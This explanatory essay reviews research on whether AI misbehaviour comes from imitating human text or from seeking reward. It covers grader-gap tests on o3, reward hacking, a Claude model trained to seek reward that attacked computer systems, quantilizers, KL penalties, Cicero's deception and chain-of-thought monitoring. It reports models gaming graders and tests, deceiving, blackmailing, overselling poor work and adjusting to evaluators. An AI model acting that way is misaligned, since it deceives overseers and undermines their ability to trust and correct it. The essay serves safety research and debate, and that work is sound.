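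Such methods have not ended misconduct by models across the industry either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases in which leading models from several developers had sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

### Siding with the grader

To test the second account, researchers need to know whether a model behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these motives by making them conflict. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

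They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the opposite. Both then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the developer prefers them

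For example, if the copies used list comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies is necessary because one copy alone might use more list comprehensions just because its documents mentioned them so often, or because it inferred that users like them too.

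The gap generally grew from early to late versions of o3. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional law against each other, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small. Reinforcement learning had thus made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

The same happened with honesty. In one test the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise, and in another it faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. The early version behaved much the same whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward completing the task. The late version's honesty depended heavily on which of these it had read.

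The researchers checked the measure on models whose motives they knew. Training an open OpenAI model to cheat for reward raised its gap from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which group each model had learned to please. However, the main result comes from a single training run, and the released o3 had further training that might have changed its behaviour.

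The method also makes the evidence about documents harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with documents alone, but in the late versions this worked because the documents changed what the model expected to be rewarded. Stories about well-behaved AIs might likewise make a reward-seeking model behave better by suggesting that good behaviour is rewarded. That explanation doesn't fit the base models Tice and colleagues tested, which had not yet been trained for reward, but it could explain part of the effect on Claude.

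### When cheating spreads

Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model might make the tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat this way during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

Reward explains why a model learns to cheat, but it doesn't directly explain why the model then misbehaves in other ways that nobody rewarded. The idea that a model imitates characters from its training text can explain this. Suppose that 90% of those characters are honest and cheat 1% of the time, while the other 10% are dishonest and cheat half the time. After one act of cheating, the probability that the character is dishonest rises from 10% to about 85%. A good predictor should then give a higher probability to other dishonest acts, just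 as it does to further mistakes on a sheet of multiplications that already contains one. Training a model to cheat may similarly push it towards a generally dishonest character.

If so, cheating should spread less when the training text gives it an innocent meaning. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that giving explicit context for bad behaviour during training, called inoculation prompting, can keep the behaviour from spreading in unintended ways. If only the reward mattered, the context should make little difference.

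Learning to cheat leads to other misconduct less reliably than the 2025 result suggested. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four open models from two families. Most learned to cheat, but other misconduct was inconsistent. When models learned about the cheats from documents, only the two Olmo models went on to cheat, and their combined misconduct scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% over two runs each. Much of that came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague. Two of the four models also behaved worse after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning.

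Golechha and colleagues also tried penalizing KL divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which developers often do to keep a model's text from changing much. The models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Their text therefore stayed closer to the original model's but described what they were doing less accurately.

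A later Anthropic experiment is clearer evidence that reward is the source. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model took seriously harmful actions to get a high score, including unauthorised attacks on computer systems. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But the trained model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misconduct wouldn't raise its score, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

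A generally villainous character would presumably have misbehaved in those situations too. The training tasks may explain the difference from the 2025 result. A model rewarded for a few tricks on coding tests could learn the tricks themselves, a cheating character or an interest in the score. When training covers 80 varied tasks, pursuing the score is the only strategy that works on all of them. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying only the number of tasks.

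### Combining the accounts

Some misconduct seems to need both explanations. In Toronto, Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that lied during a safety evaluation to a person who stood in the way of its task. The agent could have learned its methods from human writing, which contains many examples of how to win over a reluctant stranger. Its drive to finish the task at any cost, which would explain much of its tendency to deceive, looks more like a product of reward, since training scores agents on finishing.

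More training may also change the balance between imitation and reward. Claude 4's blackmail occurred in a situation its safety training had hardly covered, and training on stories and ethical advice largely removed it. As developers do more reinforcement learning, reward has more chances to override what a model learned from text, and the o3 results suggest that it does.

Lindsey (2026) remarks in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they trained directly on dilemmas like those in their tests. Test scores improved, but separate audits found no less misconduct. If deception is copied from people, the model may have learned only that one character behaves well in one kind of story. If deception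 is learned from reward, it may have learned only that good behaviour is rewarded in one kind of test. Poor generalisation therefore doesn't favour either account, though it counts against the hope that teaching a model good character will reliably affect everything it does.

It is hard to distinguish a good character from a reward-seeker with behavioural tests, because both should do well when a grader is present. Christiano told the Toronto audience that models can recognise tests and already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Lindsey's team now puts more effort into examining models' internal activity, partly to find out why a model misbehaved.

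Developers can act before settling the question. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic says it is removing training tasks that encourage misconduct and expanding its alignment training. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

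## Imitating people as a way to make AI safe

If a badly designed reward can teach a model to lie or cheat, developers could instead train the model to copy someone they trust. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano calls such a system a copycat. It predicts what its user would do and does that, so it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user would never plot to seize power, the AI wouldn't either, and nobody has to list forbidden acts.

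Christiano thought imitating people was more sensible than it first appears. A person can't be in an AI's position, but they can operate the machine by remote control, and the AI can learn from the recording. If people are bad at a task, such as controlling a robot's joints, a simpler AI can help them, and the new system can copy the person and the helper together. The predictor can also use ordinary planning software to work out which plan a person would choose, so predicting a person need not be as roundabout a way to solve a problem as it seems.

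Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. They argue that such training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from a person, which they consider a safe goal. Their argument covers only extinction, and a faithful copy of a person could still commit fraud or give bad advice.

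### An imitator that can't keep up

Christiano nevertheless concluded that the copycat has a serious flaw, because machines can't match people exactly at any complex task. He imagined a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

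The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time. The person fails in 5% of trials and never takes ten seconds, so failing sometimes matches what the person does and stacking slowly never does. A judge who sees one failure can suspect the robot at odds of 20 to 1, while a judge who sees one slow success can be certain it was the robot. KL divergence, averaged over the robot's own behaviour, also favours failing. It is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks the blocks slowly.

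How hard a machine is to tell from a person is a poor measure of harm, because how noticeable a difference is has little to do with how much damage it does. A slow robot is easy to recognise but can be harmless. A bookkeeping program that copied its owner perfectly, except that it paid a fraudster once in 10,000 invoices, would pass almost any test of a few hundred invoices.

As a remedy, Christiano suggests bringing back some maximisation, for example by having a person score how well the robot's actions achieve the demonstration's intended result. That also brings back the risk that the robot will exploit flaws in the score. Several designs try to limit this risk by letting a system improve on human behaviour without straying far from it.

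### Choosing among the best human actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem it is meant to address, a system scored on how much money it makes on the stock market but not on whether it causes a crash. The plan with the highest score may therefore be a terrible one.

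A quantilizer needs a model of what people would do and a score for each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top ones that together account for a fraction q of people's choices, and picks one of those at random in proportion to how often people would choose it. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximiser that always takes the highest-scoring action a person has any chance of taking.

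Since the probabilities of the remaining actions have to add up to one, the quantilizer divides each of them by q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people:

probability of an action ≤ human probability / q

Suppose that one human plan in a million would cause a crash, and that q is 0.01. In the worst case, all of these disastrous plans score in the top 1%, and the quantilizer has a 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand, chance of choosing one. If they all score badly, it never chooses one. A maximiser will cause a crash every time if a disastrous plan has the top score.

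*When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that quantilization is optimal when there is a limit on how many times likelier any action can become than it is for people. No other rule that keeps to the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

The limit on how often a quantilizer can take dangerous actions also applies to brilliant ones that people rarely take. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000, so a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would play it at most once in a hundred such positions. For the quantilizer to play it every time, q would have to be 0.0001, which would allow the one-in-a-million disaster to happen up to once in a hundred times.

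The guarantee also applies only to the unit the quantilizer chooses. If it picks a whole plan from the best 1%, that plan is at most 100 times as likely as it is for people. If it picks each of ten successive steps from the best 1%, a particular sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely, which is no protection. But whole plans are much harder to predict and rank than single steps. The guarantee also depends on how people behave. If one person in fifty would cut a corner, a limit of 100 times as likely allows the quantilizer to cut it every time.

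### Penalising departures from human behaviour

Developers more commonly keep a model close to human text with a KL penalty. During reinforcement learning, they maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Log loss averages over text that people wrote, but this divergence averages over what the trained model does. It therefore grows quickly if the model often does things that the base model considers very unlikely.

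The best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, has a simple form:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so reward − β ln(new probability/base probability) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives the formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula resembles the rule for updating beliefs, with the base model as the prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence.

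The table applies the formula to two tasks. In the first, people asked for 17 × 24 give the correct answer, 408, nine times in ten, and only that answer earns a reward of 1. In the second, people cause a disaster once in a million tries, and a flawed reward gives 1 for the disaster and 0 for everything else.

| β | Chance of answering 408 | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
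| 1 | 96.1% | 1 in 370,000 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 1 in 135,000 |
| 0.2 | 99.93% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0.1 | 99.9995% | 1 in 46 |
| 0.05 | practically 100% | 99.8% |

With a weak penalty, the model corrects human slips but also exploits any flaw in the reward. The formula treats both cases the same, because in each an uncommon action gets a higher reward than a common one.

If rewards range from 0 to 1, no action can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely, so a β of 0.217 gives the same hundredfold limit as the quantilizer. But developers often limit the average divergence instead, which can stay low even when rare disasters become much more likely. Suppose a system behaves exactly like a person except that it causes the one-in-a-million disaster once in a thousand tasks. Its KL divergence from the person is only 0.006 nats per task, so it would meet a limit of 0.01 nats despite causing a thousand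 times as many disasters.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy shows how an AI can benefit from staying close to human play. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They make private agreements, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time, and they need allies to do well. Researchers at Meta reported in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that a program trained only by self-play, on a version without messages, learned a style incompatible with that of programs first trained on human games.

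*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called piKL. Before each turn, the program searches for good moves but subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from a network trained to imitate human players. Its move probabilities have the same form as the formula above, with the expected result of the game as the reward. In Diplomacy without messages, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitating network and played much better. In chess and Go, search with the penalty predicted strong players' moves better than imitation alone. Ordinary search had made Maia worse at predicting human moves, so the penalty is apparently why the predictions improved.

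A later version, Diplodocus, also used the penalty during self-play. Its designers entered two copies in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, again without messages. Both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Meta's Cicero added conversation. It used piKL to predict the other players and plan its moves, and a language model trained on human games to write messages that fitted the plan. Meta entered it anonymously in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. In a seven-player game, equal players would each average 14.3%. Over 40 games, Cicero averaged 25.8% and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game.

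Playing more like people therefore made these programs better at a task that depends on cooperation, but it didn't make them harmless. Human Diplomacy players betray their allies. Meta tried to make Cicero largely honest, but a 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues described games in which it also deceived its allies.

### When the model of the person is a guess

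Nobody has a perfect model of a trusted person, so developers penalize an AI for departing from a network that has learned to imitate people from examples. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, with this substitute, the penalty can fail to stop the AI from doing things a trusted person wouldn't do.

Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since its KL divergence from the person's behaviour is only 0.005 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty for diverging from it, but takes the action once in 200 times. The system's divergence from the person, averaged over the system's own behaviour, is infinite. So a system can diverge greatly from the person even when both diverge little from the imitator.

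The gap between the imitator and the person is likely to be largest in new situations. A sensible imitator that has no data on how the person acts in a fire, for example, shouldn't rule much out, so it gives some probability to many things the person would never do. Reinforcement learning can then find whichever of these earns the highest reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then pursues the highest reward. The longer program fits the data equally well because the event hasn't happened yet. If it needs 10 extra bits, the imitator gives it at least 1/1,024 as much weight as the original. A system can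 therefore wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, however long it continues.

More training data barely helps. It doesn't reduce the weight of the longer programs, and only some of the simple events that had never happened before will occur in the new data. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data grows, the simplest event that still hasn't happened becomes more complex extremely slowly. They compare this to how self-driving car companies keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

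The researchers also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open base model. One copy played a student, and a second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher's reward depended on a third model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They set a fixed limit on the teacher's total KL divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the third model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of the budget at the start, because once a transcript contains a few empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, and staying silent uses almost no more of the budget. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original base model to this teacher 89% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats,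 the teacher was silent less consistently, but GPT-3.5 still preferred the base model 85% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total number of nats, because the average per token can make a budget look strict. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.08 nats per token. Longer conversations lower that average further, but the trained teacher was silent no less often in them. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 (e¹⁰) would repeatedly ignore a student, so the trained teacher probably differed much more from people than from the model of people.

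The experiment supports only part of the theory. The reward was crude, silence is impolite but not catastrophic, and real networks are far from the idealised imitator. It also doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviours are usually simple, an assumption the theory depends on. But training did find a simple behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out, which is the theory's central step.

### Asking for help

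Cohen and colleagues propose a deliberately pessimistic imitator as the remedy. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose one model of a driver gives braking a probability of 0.7 and swerving 0.3, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator gives braking 0.2 and swerving 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.5, it asks the person what to do.

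If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a system that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An earlier proof shows that requests for help eventually become rare.

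Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Comparing a few networks would be a rough substitute, but they might all share a blind spot, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on the comparison where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system can do.

### Which people to copy

All of these designs depend on having a person who is safe to copy. Cohen and colleagues require only that the person would avoid the particular outcome the design is meant to prevent. Almost anyone would avoid deliberately starting a pandemic, but most people tell flattering lies, so far fewer people are safe to copy when the goal is to prevent those.

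A language model's training text comes from millions of writers, including swindlers, and a model that matched the text faithfully would imitate the swindlers too. Developers can use a more selective collection, but it will contain fewer examples, so the model will have to extrapolate in more situations.

People also behave well partly because of their circumstances. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual situations. An honest shopkeeper has colleagues, limited power and a reputation to lose. If a million copies of the shopkeeper ran a country's banks, they would have very different opportunities, and records of the shopkeeper's life wouldn't show how the copies would behave.

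### Byrnes's case that decency comes from imitation

Current models partly imitate people and partly seek reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that most of their good behavior comes from imitation and that they will lose it as developers rely more on reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes reasons that random actions never accomplish anything difficult, so something must explain why an AI's actions succeed. Byrnes thinks today's language models succeed mostly because they write what a person would write in a similar situation, whereas a system built on reward succeeds because its actions are part of a plan to get what its training rewarded.

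People who act kindly usually aren't plotting, so a model that copies kind text usually isn't either. Training on human ratings then removes rude and incoherent behaviour. But it can't distinguish kindness that will last from kindness that will end when betrayal becomes advantageous, because raters see the same text in both cases. Byrnes argues that training only for success gradually favours the second kind.

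In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that imitation can't go far beyond what people have done, so developers will eventually turn to systems that search for whatever achieves a goal, and that such systems are ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) gives the example of a program that evolved to win noughts and crosses on an infinite board by asking for moves so far away that its opponent crashed. This did no harm, but Byrnes expects the same behaviour to be lethal in a system that can make plans in the real world.

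In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes links each kind of training to a different kind of misbehaviour. He doesn't think training a model to imitate people makes it perfectly well behaved.

| What training favours | Typical misbehaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text like people's | Pride, jealousy, spite | The Bing chatbot of 2023, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
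| Answers that people approve of | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Achieving the literal goal by any means | The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026 |
| Answers that another model approves of | Tricking the judge | Overselling poor work on hard tasks |

A jealous chatbot is unpleasant, but people have long experience of jealousy and can usually recognise it. Kaplan warns that limits on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. On Byrnes's view, this warning is especially serious because such limits would restrict the safer kind of training.

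### How much of a model comes from imitation

Byrnes's argument depends on how much reinforcement learning has already changed today's models. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he gives a made-up example of a hard task that an untrained network has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing. Imitating human text raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation therefore doubles the chance 322 times, and reinforcement learning doubles it about 10 more times. Byrnes agrees that the last 10 doublings make the model useful.

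A reader replied that some information matters much more than the rest. Knowing which pastry a particular bakery is famous for takes up space in a network but doesn't affect safety, whereas a model's goals might take up very little space and determine whether it is safe. Byrnes called this reasonable. It is the strongest reason not to be reassured that a large share of a model's information comes from imitation. Anthropic's experiment with a reward-seeking Claude supports it, because training on only 80 tasks drastically changed the model's behavior.

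Other critics think Byrnes is too pessimistic about what happens next. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader sees a more than 50% chance that training a good character first, and maintaining it during later training, will produce "nice AIs". Scientists and entrepreneurs pursue difficult goals without being ruthless, so an AI that had learned a character like theirs might do the same. Anthropic takes a related view in its persona selection model, a version of the idea that an assistant is a character drawn from human text.

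Byrnes replies with a thought experiment that asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, would invent new sciences as people have. They would have to keep learning, and they would need some test for which new ideas to keep. If the test is whether an idea achieves a goal, then over the centuries it would shape more of the models' behaviour, and human text would shape less. A critic answers that people invented sciences without all becoming ruthless, because they kept their social instincts. Byrnes agrees about people but doubts that models trained to imitate them would keep those instincts through so much new learning.

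*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can easily select a helpful character from those in human text, but doubts that it makes sense to ask what character a superintelligence should have. People have written a great deal from experience about kind doctors and honest clerks, but no one has met a benevolent superintelligence, so a model can only extrapolate from fiction or from people with far less power.

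Both sides assume that current models are mostly decent, which is open to dispute. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work on hard tasks, oversell the results and invent nonsensical excuses for stopping early. These observations come mainly from two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually demanding work. They fit quite well with Byrnes's account, which predicts such behaviour in models trained to satisfy a judge, and less well with the hope that a good character will survive later training.

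I think the evidence supports Byrnes on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

Reward training has produced some ruthless behavior, but developers have reduced it with further training. Nobody has measured how either effect grows over the very long period of learning he has in mind.

### Reasoning that people can read

Imitating people also makes a model easier to monitor, whether or not it has good character. A model that learned from human text writes its chain of thought in ordinary language, so people and monitoring programs can read it. For example, a coding agent might write that the tests check only one output file and that it plans to put the expected values there. The finished program may look legitimate, but a monitor that reads the plan can stop the agent before it acts.

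Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that models' reasoning will stay readable. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so training can replace readable intermediate steps with a private shorthand if that works better. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that reinforcement learning is working properly once models "cease to speak English" in their chains of thought. Current reasoning can be odd, but it is much closer to English than to random tokens. Byrnes takes this as evidence that reward hasn't transformed the models. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, has argued that reasoning will stay readable for some time because most of the models' ability comes from imitation.

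Readable reasoning can still mislead. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that it may be compressed, leave things out, use words with changed meanings, or fail to reflect what produced the answer. The KL penalty that Golechha and colleagues tried made this last problem worse.

A different design could let models reason without writing text. Today's models have to write down intermediate results on long problems and read them back, but researchers are already working on networks that pass these results along as lists of numbers. Another commenter argues that the current design suits training on existing text, because a transformer can process that text in parallel, but that this advantage will shrink as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

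With such a network, a monitor would see the agent's actions but not its written plan. Investigators would also lose the easiest way to find out whether a harmful act was a mistake, a misunderstanding or an attempt to get a higher score. They could still examine the network's internal activity, but they would need tools to translate it and would have to check the translation.
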